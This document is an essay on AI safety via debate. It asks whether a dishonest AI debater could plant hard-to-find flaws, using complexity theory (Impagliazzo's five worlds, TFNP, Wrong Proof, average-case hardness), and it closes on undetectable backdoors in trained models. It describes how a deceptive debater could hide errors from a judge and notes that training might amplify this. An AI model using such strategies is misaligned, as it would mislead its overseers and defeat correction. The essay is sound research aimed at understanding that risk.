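Whether a hard-to-find flaw can be planted with little computation depends on facts about computation that nobody has established. Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* describes five possible worlds, each consistent with what was known at the time. It illustrates them with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards, so he needs a problem whose solution is easy to check.

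In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something close to it holds, and Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn any method for checking an answer into a method for finding one. Andrews (2011) explains in *The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo* that if P equals NP, an efficient algorithm can find an input x with f(x) = y, because a candidate x is easy to check. An honest debater could therefore find any flaw that a judge would recognize on seeing it.

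In Heuristica, hard problems exist but take a long time to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes more than a month. This is close to the hopeful view of debate, in which building a hard-to-find flaw takes about as much computation as locating it. But Impagliazzo points out that the time required can compound when each problem arises from the solution to the previous one. If solving a problem always takes twice as long as thinking it up, the total time triples at each step and is about 59,000 times the original after ten steps. A long debate in which each subclaim arises from earlier work might become intractable in the same way.

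In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to make but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can set problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. Any procedure for making a problem together with its solution defines a function from random bits to problems. If no function is one-way, Gauss can work back from the problem to random bits that would have produced it, run the procedure on them and read off a solution. So without one-way functions, nobody can efficiently plant a hard-to-find flaw and know where it is.

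Barnes and Christiano's recipe could still work in Pessiland, because it needs hard problems with unknown answers, and Pessiland has those. Obfuscation would therefore remain possible even if planters were ruled out.

In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can finally give Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve but Grouse can. He picks x, computes y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for any input that gives y. Cryptomania adds public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over a channel that anyone can read, but planting a flaw doesn't require it.

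| World | What holds there | Planting a flaw | Borrowing hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | Fails | Fails |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding them takes long | Costs about as much as locating the flaw | Works if the question happens to be a rare hard case |
| Pessiland | Typical problems can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Fails | Can work |
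| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Can work | Can work |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Can work | Can work |

Impagliazzo leaves aside how fast a polynomial-time algorithm is in practice. If the best algorithm in Algorithmica took n²⁰ steps, a problem of size 128 would need 2¹⁴⁰ steps, so the honest debater would lose there too.

### The assumptions in December 2026

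P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) warned in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that an AI solution would endanger bank transactions and nuclear secrets. Only a practical algorithm showing that P equals NP would do that. A proof that they differ would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds possible, including the two in which planting a hard-to-find flaw takes more than a little computation.

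On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Theorists had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs show that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in an n-by-n table, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. They establish worst-case hardness but don't provide a way to make hard problems with known solutions, so they don't help someone plant a hard-to-find flaw.

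AI systems have also weakened some candidate one-way functions. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that is secure only if its secret keys are hard to compute from its public ones. In July 2026, Anthropic released an attack on HAWK that its model Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the work still grows exponentially with key size. HAWK's key generation could therefore still be one-way in the formal sense, but a flaw hidden behind its smallest version would now be much easier to find.

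The quantum algorithm behind the rumors of late November changed less. It attacks lattice problems, the basis of the main new encryption standards. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and Anthropic's findings include no new way to break the standards with conventional computers.

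A more important disclosure came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected schemes or publish their methods, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on a discovery. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Estimates of the work needed to factor RSA-2048 are based only on published methods, so locating the flaw may take less work than estimated.

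None of this shows that one-way functions do not exist. Someone planting a flaw needs only one that works, and can choose among many candidates. RSA and elliptic curves rely on algebraic structure that public-key cryptography needs but one-way functions in general do not. Pimpale (2026) argues in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that the assumptions behind public-key encryption are shaky. Even if all public-key encryption failed, the result could be Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where one-way functions still exist and planting a flaw still takes little computation.

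The discoveries show that an AI system can find shortcuts that human experts missed, and an honest debater of similar ability might do the same. But it might not be allowed to try, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### From a puzzle to an argument about physics, law or code

Code is the easiest place to plant a flaw. Someone writing a program can add a line that makes it crash whenever f(input) = y, and then claim that it never crashes. Testers will almost certainly miss the one input that triggers the crash. However, a reviewer who reads the program will see a check with no evident purpose, and can ask for its removal without finding that input. A backdoor in a trained neural network is much harder to spot because the network has no such readable line. The debater can't plant a flaw in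 a program that the user supplies.

The same distinction applies in law and physics. A debater drafting a contract with thousands of interlocking clauses could model it on a satisfiability puzzle, plant one way to comply with every clause, and claim that there is none. If it were interpreting an existing contract, it would have to work with the clauses already there. In physics, finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a disordered magnet can be as hard as any problem in NP. But a debater answering a question about a particular magnet can't choose the forces between its atoms, so it could use this difficulty only if that magnet happened to be a hard case.

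Mathematicians have proved that several other problems are hard if planted clique is. Kunisky and Mao's list of these problems includes finding hidden communities in a network and finding a few variables that account for much of the variation in a data set. These results bring planted problems closer to questions that scientists ask. But they apply to data in which someone has placed the pattern at random, and they don't show how to turn a fixed question about a real data set into a planted one.

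To use a planted problem on a question someone else has set, the debater must connect the two. Suppose it wants to defend a false answer F. It claims that no input gives y, and that if no input gives y, then F is true. The opponent cannot refute the first claim, but it can challenge the second, and under Irving and colleagues' rules exposing one flaw is enough to win.

In formal logic, the connecting claim is true because its premise is false. But the planter's only proof of this is w, and a judge who sees w will also see that some input does give y. If the planter keeps w secret, it has to find other reasons why a fact about f should bear on an iceberg or a contract. No known theorem guarantees that such reasons exist, or that a judge would find them plausible. The planter would have to fall back on Barnes and Christiano's recipe and search the subject itself for suitable claims.

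## How hard is it to find an error that is known to exist?

An honest debater who knows that a conclusion is false also knows that at least one step in the argument for it is wrong, so the search for a wrong step must have an answer. Complexity theorists study such searches under the name TFNP, short for "total function NP". A TFNP problem is defined by a relation R(x, y), and the task is to find a solution y when given x. "NP" means that an efficient algorithm can check whether y is a solution for x, and that the length of y is at most a fixed power of the length of x. "Total" means that every x has at least one such solution.

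The pigeonhole principle gives a simple example. Among 367 people, at least two share a birthday, and sorting the people by birthday finds a pair. The same argument applies to a short program that turns each n-bit string into an n-bit string, with inputs in place of people and outputs in place of birthdays. If the program never outputs n zeros, its 2ⁿ inputs have at most 2ⁿ − 1 different outputs, so two inputs must give the same output. The task in the problem called Pigeonhole Circuit is to find two such inputs, or one that gives n zeros.

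When n = 256, the list of outputs is too long to write out, let alone sort. If only one pair of inputs collides, someone trying inputs at random would have to run the program on a large share of them before trying both. The counting argument doesn't help find the pair, because it would be the same whichever pair collided.

### A very long proof with a mistake in it

Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017), in *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*, turned the search for a faulty step into a TFNP problem called Wrong Proof. An instance is a small program (formally, a Boolean circuit) that describes a formal proof with 2ⁿ lines. Given a line number, the program returns the statement on that line and the numbers of the earlier lines it supposedly follows from. Checking any one line takes little computation. Because two lines at known positions contradict each other and the rules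 of inference are consistent, at least one line does not follow as the program claims. The task is to find such a line.

A toy version can use the number 77, which the Miller-Rabin test shows is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater argues in eight lines that 77 is prime. Line 1 is empty. In each later line i, the debater claims that no number from 2 to i divides 77, citing line i − 1 and the claim that i does not divide 77. If line 8 is true, then 77 is prime, because any composite number below 81 has a divisor from 2 to 8. The test shows that 77 is not prime, so at least one line must be wrong.

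The error is in line 7. Line 8 is also false, but it follows correctly from line 7, so a judge who checked only line 8 would find no mistake. Lines 1 to 6 are true and lines 7 and 8 are false, so an opponent who could tell which lines were true would find the error quickly by binary search.

A program that generates this argument only has to insert i into a template, and adapting the program to RSA-2048 means changing one number. The argument then has nearly 2¹⁰²⁴ lines, and the only faulty line is the one numbered with the smaller prime factor. As in the factoring debate, halving the argument does not help an opponent who cannot tell which lines are true.

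Goldberg and Papadimitriou prove that the same method works for every satisfiability puzzle. Given a puzzle, they construct a program that describes a long argument. The argument goes through the possible assignments one at a time and concludes that none satisfies the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the argument is correct. If it has one, the argument contains at least one error, and anyone who finds an error can quickly read off a solution. Finding an error is therefore essentially as hard as solving the puzzle, while the computation needed to build the program grows only polynomially with the puzzle's length.

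An instance of Wrong Proof also needs a correct proof that a solution exists. For Pigeonhole Circuit, this proof removes one input and one output at a time until two inputs are left with a single output. Similar proofs exist for several other well-known families of total problems, including the search for a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone). An efficient method for finding errors in such proofs would solve all of these problems.

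### How closely this resembles a debate

Debaters can turn any proof of this kind into a recursive debate. The first debater claims that every line from 1 to 2ⁿ follows as stated, and the debaters halve the range until one line is left for the judge to check. This takes n rounds and about 2n claims, so nobody writes out the other lines.

The program in Wrong Proof is fixed before the search begins, whereas a debater can invent its subclaims as it goes along. Cross-examination removes much of this freedom.

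A bigger difference is that the rules of a formal proof are consistent, so a contradiction can only come from an error, whereas human judgement is not guaranteed to be consistent. If a judge's standards for an acceptable step are slightly inconsistent, a false conclusion can follow from steps that the judge would accept individually. The honest debater is then searching for an error that the judge would not recognize, and no amount of computation will help. Wrong Proof therefore models the more favorable situation, in which the judge would always recognize the faulty step if someone pointed to it.

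### Where factoring belongs

Factoring is a total problem, because every composite number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and there is an efficient test for whether a number is composite. It is also unusual among hard problems because the complete list of N's prime factors is a short proof of the answer to "does N have a factor between 2 and X?", whether that answer is yes or no. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, calls the difficulty of factoring "one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory".

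*Integer factoring and modular square roots* (Jeřábek, 2012) connects factoring to the pigeonhole principle. It uses the Jacobi symbol, which an efficient algorithm can compute for two numbers a and N without factoring N. If the symbol is 1 and N is prime, some square leaves the same remainder as a when divided by N. If the symbol is 1 and N is composite, there may be no such square, but there is always a divisor of N other than 1 and N to find.

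For N = 77 and a = 6, the symbol is 1, but no square leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77, so the only valid answers are 7 and 11. When N is the product of two odd primes, about half of the numbers with symbol 1 are, like 6, not remainders of squares, so solving the problem for a few random choices of a usually gives a factor. Jeřábek proves that an efficient method for finding collisions in programs with twice as many inputs as outputs would solve such instances and therefore factor any number.

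The random choices are unnecessary if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, because trying small numbers in order is enough. Working with Anthropic's Claude, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the version Jeřábek needs and announced it on November 20, 2026 (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Jeřábek's result therefore now holds without randomness. The proof does not make factoring any easier, and Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) explains that it has no consequences for encryption.

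Recursive debate suits problems that break down into smaller versions of themselves, as counting primes does. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (2022) gives evidence that factoring is not one of them. If an efficient algorithm could factor any number using solutions to smaller instances, factoring would belong to UEOPL, one of the lowest known classes of total problems. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists. So an honest debater probably can't find the factors of RSA-2048 by factoring smaller numbers.

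### Making hard problems that always have a solution

P ≠ NP is probably too weak an assumption to show that any total problem is hard. Suppose every satisfiability puzzle could be translated into a TFNP instance whose solutions settled whether the puzzle was solvable. Every unsolvable puzzle would then have a short proof that it was unsolvable, since anyone could check a solution to its instance. This would imply NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

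Some cryptographic assumptions are clearly strong enough to imply that a total problem, one that always has a solution, can be hard. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the example of one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange the strings of each length. Every output has exactly one input, so inverting the function is a total problem, and it is hard by assumption. But nobody knows how to build a one-way permutation from an arbitrary one-way function.

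*The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness* (Hubáček, Naor and Yogev, 2016) makes a much weaker assumption, that some NP problem is hard on average. This means that an efficient procedure can generate instances for which no efficient algorithm can tell whether a solution exists with noticeably better accuracy than a coin flip. The paper proves that, under this assumption, some total problem is also hard on average, though its definition may need a separate piece of fixed information for each problem size.

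In their construction, the solver receives many puzzles at once and needs to solve only one of them. Suppose the generator uses 100 random bits and half of its puzzles are solvable. The construction fixes a list of 200 strings, called shifts. An instance is a 100-bit string r, and each shift flips some of the bits of r to produce the random bits for one puzzle. If the shifts are chosen at random, the chance that all 200 puzzles are unsolvable is 2⁻²⁰⁰ for any particular r. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ possible values of r, so the chance that any of them leaves the solver with no solvable puzzle is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Nearly every list therefore gives every instance at least one solvable puzzle.

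The combined problem stays hard because each of its puzzles is an ordinary random puzzle. An algorithm that often solved one of the 200 could be used to solve an original puzzle by placing it at random among 199 others, and this would succeed at least 1/200 as often. The solver sees the random bits r, which would make a planted clique easy to find because they reveal its location. But Hubáček and colleagues prove that any NP problem that is hard on average can be converted into one that stays hard when the random bits are public.

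The fixed information in their theorem is the list of shifts. To generate a suitable list efficiently without randomness, they also assume that some function computable in 2^O(n) steps requires circuits of size 2^Ω(n), even if the circuits can settle in one step any question of the form "for every r, is there a w such that ...?" A debater would hardly need this second assumption, because a random list almost always works.

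Pass and Venkitasubramaniam avoid the second assumption in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019). They prove that if some NP problem is hard on average, then there is a one-way function, a TFNP problem that is hard on average, or both. In either case, someone can efficiently generate true statements of the form "this problem has a solution" for which no efficient algorithm can find the solution. So a guarantee that a theorem is true does not, in general, make it easier to prove.

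The theorem assumes that every efficient algorithm fails at all sufficiently large problem sizes, but concludes only that every efficient algorithm fails at infinitely many sizes. The new problem could therefore be easy at some sizes.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's proof treats the search as a game. A challenger sends many random puzzles, and the solver wins by solving at least a third of them. Fewer than a third may be solvable, so the proof adds a round that ensures a winning answer always exists. If there are no one-way functions, a standard technique can then compress the game back to one challenge and one answer without making it easy. The challenge is a random string that always has a winning answer, which makes the game a TFNP problem. If one-way functions do exist, the challenger can plant a problem, as Professor Grouse does in Minicrypt.

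### Which assumptions are enough for an obfuscated argument?

Together, these theorems give a method for making obfuscated arguments. The debater generates a problem that is certain to have a solution, as Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's theorem allows, and translates it into a satisfiability puzzle. It then uses Goldberg and Papadimitriou's construction to argue that the puzzle has no solution. This all takes polynomial time. The conclusion is false, and anyone who found an error in the argument could use it to solve the original problem, which no efficient algorithm can solve. Assuming that some NP problem is hard on average at all large sizes is enough for the method to work, though possibly only at some sizes.

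The method works even in Pessiland, where there are no one-way functions and a debater can't plant a flaw while knowing where it is. Because the problem is total, both debaters would know that the conclusion was false, but neither could find the error.

If one-way functions do exist, the debater may be the only one who knows that the conclusion is false. Hubáček and colleagues show how to share this knowledge without giving away the solution. In their problem Invert-Either, the maker supplies two strings, y and y′, with a proof that the function f outputs at least one of them. The proof does not help anyone find an input that produces either string. If no two inputs of f give the same output, the problem has at most two solutions. A dishonest debater would have no reason to attach a proof that its own claim was false, but the example shows that it can be easy to know a solution exists and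 hard to find one, even when there are only one or two.

Theorists know less about the more natural total problems. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has shown that one-way functions alone make any of the standard classes hard, including the pigeonhole class. *One-Way Functions vs. TFNP* (Folwarczný, Göös and colleagues, 2023) describes a conjecture that no proof can derive the hardness of any total problem from one-way functions alone if it uses them only as a black box.

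Fleming and colleagues instead assume that everyone can query the same random function, an idealized version of the hash functions used in cryptography. They prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is then hard on average, which had been a long-standing open problem. Any solver that makes only polynomially many queries almost always fails. Polynomially many queries are enough for UEOPL, but the computation between queries may be infeasible. It is not known whether a real hash function can replace the random one in the Nash result.

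These conclusions all depend on unproved assumptions, which can turn out to be false. An algorithm found in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the best existing solvers in practice. Ruling out obfuscated arguments of this kind would require a much stronger result, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far from efficient.

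The method also produces arguments only about artificial puzzles, and none of these theorems helps a dishonest debater connect such a puzzle to a question someone else has set.

### Why length matters

If the dishonest debater has to write out its whole argument, an opponent can find any error by checking every line. Checking a million lines at a thousandth of a second each takes about 17 minutes. The Wrong Proof problem is hard only because a small program can describe exponentially many lines.

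The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis shows how long a fully written argument can be. Alpöge released about 17 million lines, in 175,187 files, written in the proof-checking language Lean. Rubinstein's checks finished the next day and found no errors. Lean would have reported the location of any invalid step. Seventeen million is about 2²⁴, so the analogous argument about RSA-2048 would be around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long.

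This protection applies only if the judge or the opponent can check each written step directly. The claim "no number from 2 to 2¹⁰²⁴ divides RSA-2048" can be written on one line, but the argument for it is longer.

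## Do typical arguments hide flaws, or only the hardest ones?

Goldberg and Papadimitriou's construction makes finding an error as hard as solving a satisfiability puzzle. *Degrees of Freedom for Critical Random 2-SAT* (2025) points out that most such puzzles people meet in practice are easy, and an easy puzzle gives a dishonest debater little protection. The danger from obfuscated arguments therefore depends on which instances of a hard problem turn up in debates.

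Average-case hardness, also called distributional hardness, depends on both a problem and a distribution, which is a rule for drawing inputs at random. A problem is hard on average under a distribution if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the inputs drawn from it. The same problem can therefore be hard under one distribution and easy under another, whereas worst-case hardness depends only on the problem.

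"Fast on typical inputs" is harder to define than it sounds. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider an algorithm that takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. The bad input comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds one step to the average. A second algorithm that always takes the square of that time needs 4ⁿ steps on the bad input, which adds 2ⁿ to its average, although it is still fast on every other input. The median is no better, since it ignores an algorithm's failure on 30% of inputs. Leonid Levin's definition avoids both problems by requiring that, for some constant c > 0 and every T,

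Pr[ running time > T ] ≤ poly(n)/Tᶜ,

where poly(n) is a fixed power of n. Very long runs are acceptable if they are rare enough. With c = 1 and a bound of n²/T, at most one input in a million takes more than a trillion steps when n is 1,000.

### Random puzzles away from the threshold

Random satisfiability shows how much worst-case and typical hardness can differ. Satisfiability with three conditions per clause is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for every instance would give one for every problem in NP. But when the clauses are drawn at random, almost every large puzzle has a solution if there are fewer than about 4.26 clauses per variable, and almost none does if there are more. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran a standard solver on puzzles with 75 variables and found that the number of guesses it needed peaked near this threshold.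 Below the threshold, a method called survey propagation finds solutions even with more than 100,000 variables, according to *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026).

An algorithm that only has to be right most of the time can skip the search and just count the clauses, answering "solvable" below the threshold and "unsolvable" above it. Zhang and colleagues found a cruder version of this shortcut in language models. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 puzzles, and many scored well while calling nearly everything solvable. They then made pairs of almost identical puzzles, only one of which had a solution, and gave credit only when a model got both right, so a model that always answers "solvable" scores zero.

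In a debate, a model that relies on such regularities may reach the right answer but have no argument for it. A random puzzle with ten clauses per variable almost certainly has no solution, but this is hard to prove. The best efficient methods that Bogdanov and Trevisan describe need more than about n^1.5 clauses for n variables. With 10,000 variables, that is a million clauses, or 100 per variable. Uriel Feige conjectured that no efficient method works at any fixed ratio. If so, an honest debater who says that the puzzle has no solution is nearly always right but cannot prove it. The judge may be unable to tell this debater from a dishonest one who says the same about a puzzle with a planted solution.

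Random puzzles can also be hard to solve when solutions exist. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) reviews the case where each clause has k conditions and k is large. Solutions exist up to about 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best known search algorithm stops working at about 2ᵏ (ln k)/k. For k = 20, these formulas give roughly 727,000 and 157,000. Between the two densities, a typical puzzle has solutions, but no known algorithm finds them efficiently, and researchers conjecture that none can.

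Even where typical inputs are easier than the hardest ones, they may still be hard to solve. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) proves that many central NP-complete problems take exponentially less time on inputs with a fairly regular structure. But an algorithm that takes 1.5ⁿ steps is exponentially faster than one that takes 2ⁿ, and it still needs about 10³⁵ steps when n = 200.

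### Problems whose typical instances are as hard as any

A problem is random self-reducible if an algorithm that works on a small share of inputs can be turned into one that works on all of them. The standard example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by a prime p.

Suppose an algorithm can find the exponent for only 1% of remainders, and someone needs the exponent for one of the others. They pick a random number b, multiply the remainder by gᵇ, divide by p again and give the algorithm the new remainder. If g's powers produce every nonzero remainder, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the algorithm has a 1% chance of succeeding. When it succeeds, subtracting b from its answer gives x. Each answer is easy to check, and finding x takes about 100 attempts on average.

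In the earlier example with powers of 2 and the prime 11, the algorithm might start looking for the exponent for 9 by picking b = 7. Dividing 2⁷ by 11 leaves remainder 7, so the new number is 9 × 7 = 63, which leaves remainder 8. If the algorithm finds that the exponent for 8 is 3, then the exponent for 9 is 3 − 7 = −4. Exponents repeat every 10 steps here, so −4 is equivalent to 6, and 2⁶ = 64 does leave remainder 9.

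A debater who hides a flaw behind a discrete logarithm therefore doesn't have to look for an especially hard exponent, because a random one is as hard as any. It does have to choose the prime carefully, because if p − 1 has only small prime factors, every exponent is easy to find. The reduction also helps the honest debater, who can turn a method that works on 1% of cases into one that works on all of them.

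Lattice problems have a stronger property. A lattice is the grid of points that whole-number combinations of n vectors can reach in n-dimensional space, and a central problem is to estimate the length of its shortest nonzero vector. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai constructed a function and showed that anyone who could efficiently invert it on random inputs could also estimate this length, to within a fixed power of n, for every lattice. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that later work tightened the estimate to within a factor of roughly n. Finding a flaw hidden behind a random instance of such a function would be at least as hard as making this estimate for the hardest lattices. But evidence suggests that making estimates this rough is not NP-hard, so the guarantee probably doesn't extend to the hardest problems in NP.

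Nobody knows whether NP problems must be hard in typical cases if they are hard in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that one common type of proof, a reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, cannot establish this unless a widely doubted equality between complexity classes holds. The question is open even for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class that contains the questions a debate with a fixed number of turns could settle if the debaters had unlimited computing power. According to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the best result so far is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 proof that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then algorithms can solve every instance in 2^O(n/log n) steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 1,000, which is far below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still infeasible. Goldberg and colleagues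 also prove that closing the remaining gap will require techniques that fail when every algorithm can consult an arbitrary oracle.

So Impagliazzo's Heuristica, where hard instances exist but take a long time to find, remains possible.

### Who picks the question and who picks the argument

Training data supplies the questions in a debate. In the model from *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, for example, the environment poses each question, and the debaters supply the answer and all the arguments. Most of these questions may be ordinary, but the dishonest debater decides how to divide its claim into subclaims, and it can choose an unusual division because it is hard to check. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem as a dishonest system choosing adversarially how to recurse.

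The difficulty of a question is a poor guide to the difficulty of the arguments over it. Efficient algorithms can determine whether any whole number is prime, so that question is easy even in the worst case. But the argument about intervals turns it into a search for factors, which is hard for numbers like RSA-2048.

Ordinary questions give some protection. Suppose training asks whether random 617-digit numbers are prime, and the honest debater can find any prime factor of up to 60 digits, which is possible with existing methods but takes a lot of computation. Only about one such number in 300 is composite with no prime factor that small. The dishonest debater can use the argument about intervals on these numbers, but the honest debater will catch it on the other composites. If the dishonest debater could choose the number, it would multiply two large primes and never be caught.

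A dishonest debater is less powerful than the adversary in worst-case theory because its computing power is limited. It generates its subclaims with an efficient procedure, so they follow a samplable distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a single distribution under which every NP problem is as hard on average as in the worst case, but no efficient procedure is known for drawing inputs from it. P ≠ NP alone is not known to be enough for a debater to succeed if it has to generate its own hard subclaims.

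### Reasons to expect few hidden flaws

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* offers a general reason for optimism. It argues that AI is unlikely ever to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, based on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer (or a quantum one) can efficiently simulate any physical device that computes. If a system seems to solve one of these problems, it has probably learned something about the inputs that occur in nature. The paper's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Simplified models of protein folding are NP-hard, but AlphaFold only has to deal with proteins like those that evolution produced, which usually fold reliably.

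If debaters mostly argue about things they have learned in this way, both will know the same regularities, and the honest one can use them to spot a subclaim that breaks the pattern. This supports optimism about the questions being debated more than about the arguments debaters choose. Evolution doesn't select proteins for being hard to predict, but a debater whose reward depends on an undetected flaw has a strong incentive to argue outside the familiar distribution.

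Irving pointed out in the reply to Barnes (*All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*) that factoring is also unusual in allowing no gradual progress. In most searches for the best option, extra effort helps. For example, if two debaters look for the cheapest delivery route by trying routes at random, and the honest debater can try ten times as many, the honest debater will find the better route about ten times out of eleven.

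However, some searches for the best option are like factoring, in that finding a better partial answer doesn't help find the best one. In a random graph with a million vertices, simple methods that add one vertex at a time find cliques of about 20 vertices. If someone has planted a clique of 100, finding one of 21 or 22 doesn't help locate it. So whether a task allows gradual progress can depend on who made the instance.

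An honest debater might exploit the distribution of subclaims by testing its opponent on similar ones, as in the 2024 proposal where a challenger sets related problems whose solutions it already knows. A reader objected that the dishonest debater could answer "I don't know". Irving replied that this answer would count against the debater only with a "coupling argument" showing that the test problem and the original were of related difficulty, and that nobody on the project knew how to formalize this usefully. Random self-reducibility would provide such an argument for discrete logarithms. The challenger picks a random exponent, computes the remainder and asks its opponent for the exponent. A debater with a general method for its own subclaims could answer, so failing to answer suggests that it has no such method.

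Other problems do not allow this test. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of proof of work, the puzzle Bitcoin miners solve. The solver receives a random string and must find a second string such that hashing the two together gives an output of a rare form. To make a random puzzle with a known answer, the challenger would have to do the same work as the solver.

### One hard family is enough

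Barnes and Christiano thought their physics debates suggested there may be "fairly general dishonest strategies", rather than just a few special circumstances in which debate fails. Barnes was less sure by 2025, and commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it was "definitely plausible" that the recipe for obfuscating arbitrary claims does not work, given relatively weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

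But even if hard subclaims are rare in normal arguments, a dishonest debater can do well with just one family of them that it can reach from many questions. If such families exist, they exist in many subjects. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that if any NP problem is hard under some samplable distribution, then every NP-hard problem is hard under a samplable distribution of its own. Zhang and colleagues list scheduling, packing, robot movement and network configuration among tasks at least as hard as 3-SAT. In principle, a dishonest debater could translate a cryptographic puzzle into a staff scheduling problem and claim that no timetable meets the constraints.

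A timetable made this way would look strange. Bogdanov and Trevisan call the distributions such translations produce "very unnatural", and an honest debater could point out that no real workplace has thousands of rules with this pattern. The dishonest debater would also have to connect the timetable to the question, so Barnes's more hopeful view could still be right.

Training could make a rare kind of argument common if that kind often wins. As a simple model, suppose 1% of a dishonest debater's arguments use a hard family and win 90% of the time, while its other arguments win 10% of the time. If each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares, the hard family accounts for about 8% of arguments after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. The frequency of obfuscation before training would therefore be a poor guide to its frequency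 afterwards. This model leaves out how the honest debater and the judge would adapt.

### What an average-case guarantee leaves exposed

Training rewards a model for its performance across many questions, so an average-case guarantee can be enough to shape its general behavior. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove such a guarantee, in which an honest opponent wins on average against a dishonest debater. If lying loses on average over the training questions, a model that routinely lies will receive less reward than one that is usually honest.

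The same average can hide failures concentrated on rare questions. Suppose a system is guaranteed to answer at least 99.9% of questions correctly, and a wrong answer would be disastrous on one question in 10,000. The system could get every one of those questions wrong and still meet the guarantee. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accepts that training will reach only an approximate equilibrium, so the system's outputs will differ slightly from those the protocol is meant to produce. Small errors scattered over routine questions may be tolerable because people can often correct them later, but the same number of errors would not be tolerable if they were concentrated on questions such as whether to release a dangerous design.

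Judging mistakes can make this worse. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that, for every number d, there are settings in which the debaters can limit themselves to d wrong answers if the judge is reliable, but the number can grow in proportion to k times d if the judge's verdict can be corrupted in k rounds. With ordinary labels instead of debates, the error rate eventually settles close to the rate of bad feedback. The theorem covers only corrupted verdicts. A wrong answer is also rewarded when the judge rules correctly on a debate in which the honest side failed to find the flaw, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

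Testing is a poor way to rule out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs on fewer than one question in a million, testers would need to find no errors on about three million random questions, and they would have to know the right answer to each. They would also have to draw the questions from the same distribution as the questions people will give the system, which is difficult if people want it to do new research. Li and colleagues list the average-case guarantee as a limitation of prover-estimator debate, and design their own protocol to give a worst-case guarantee.

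## What do undetectable backdoors in trained models show about hidden flaws?

Rare failures are even harder to find when someone deliberately hides them. A backdoor is a change to a trained model that makes it misbehave only on inputs with a secret trigger. Cryptographers have proved that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor with very little computation and that, under standard assumptions, nobody else can feasibly detect it. This is strong evidence that hiding a flaw can take little computation, although the proof is about flaws in models rather than in arguments.

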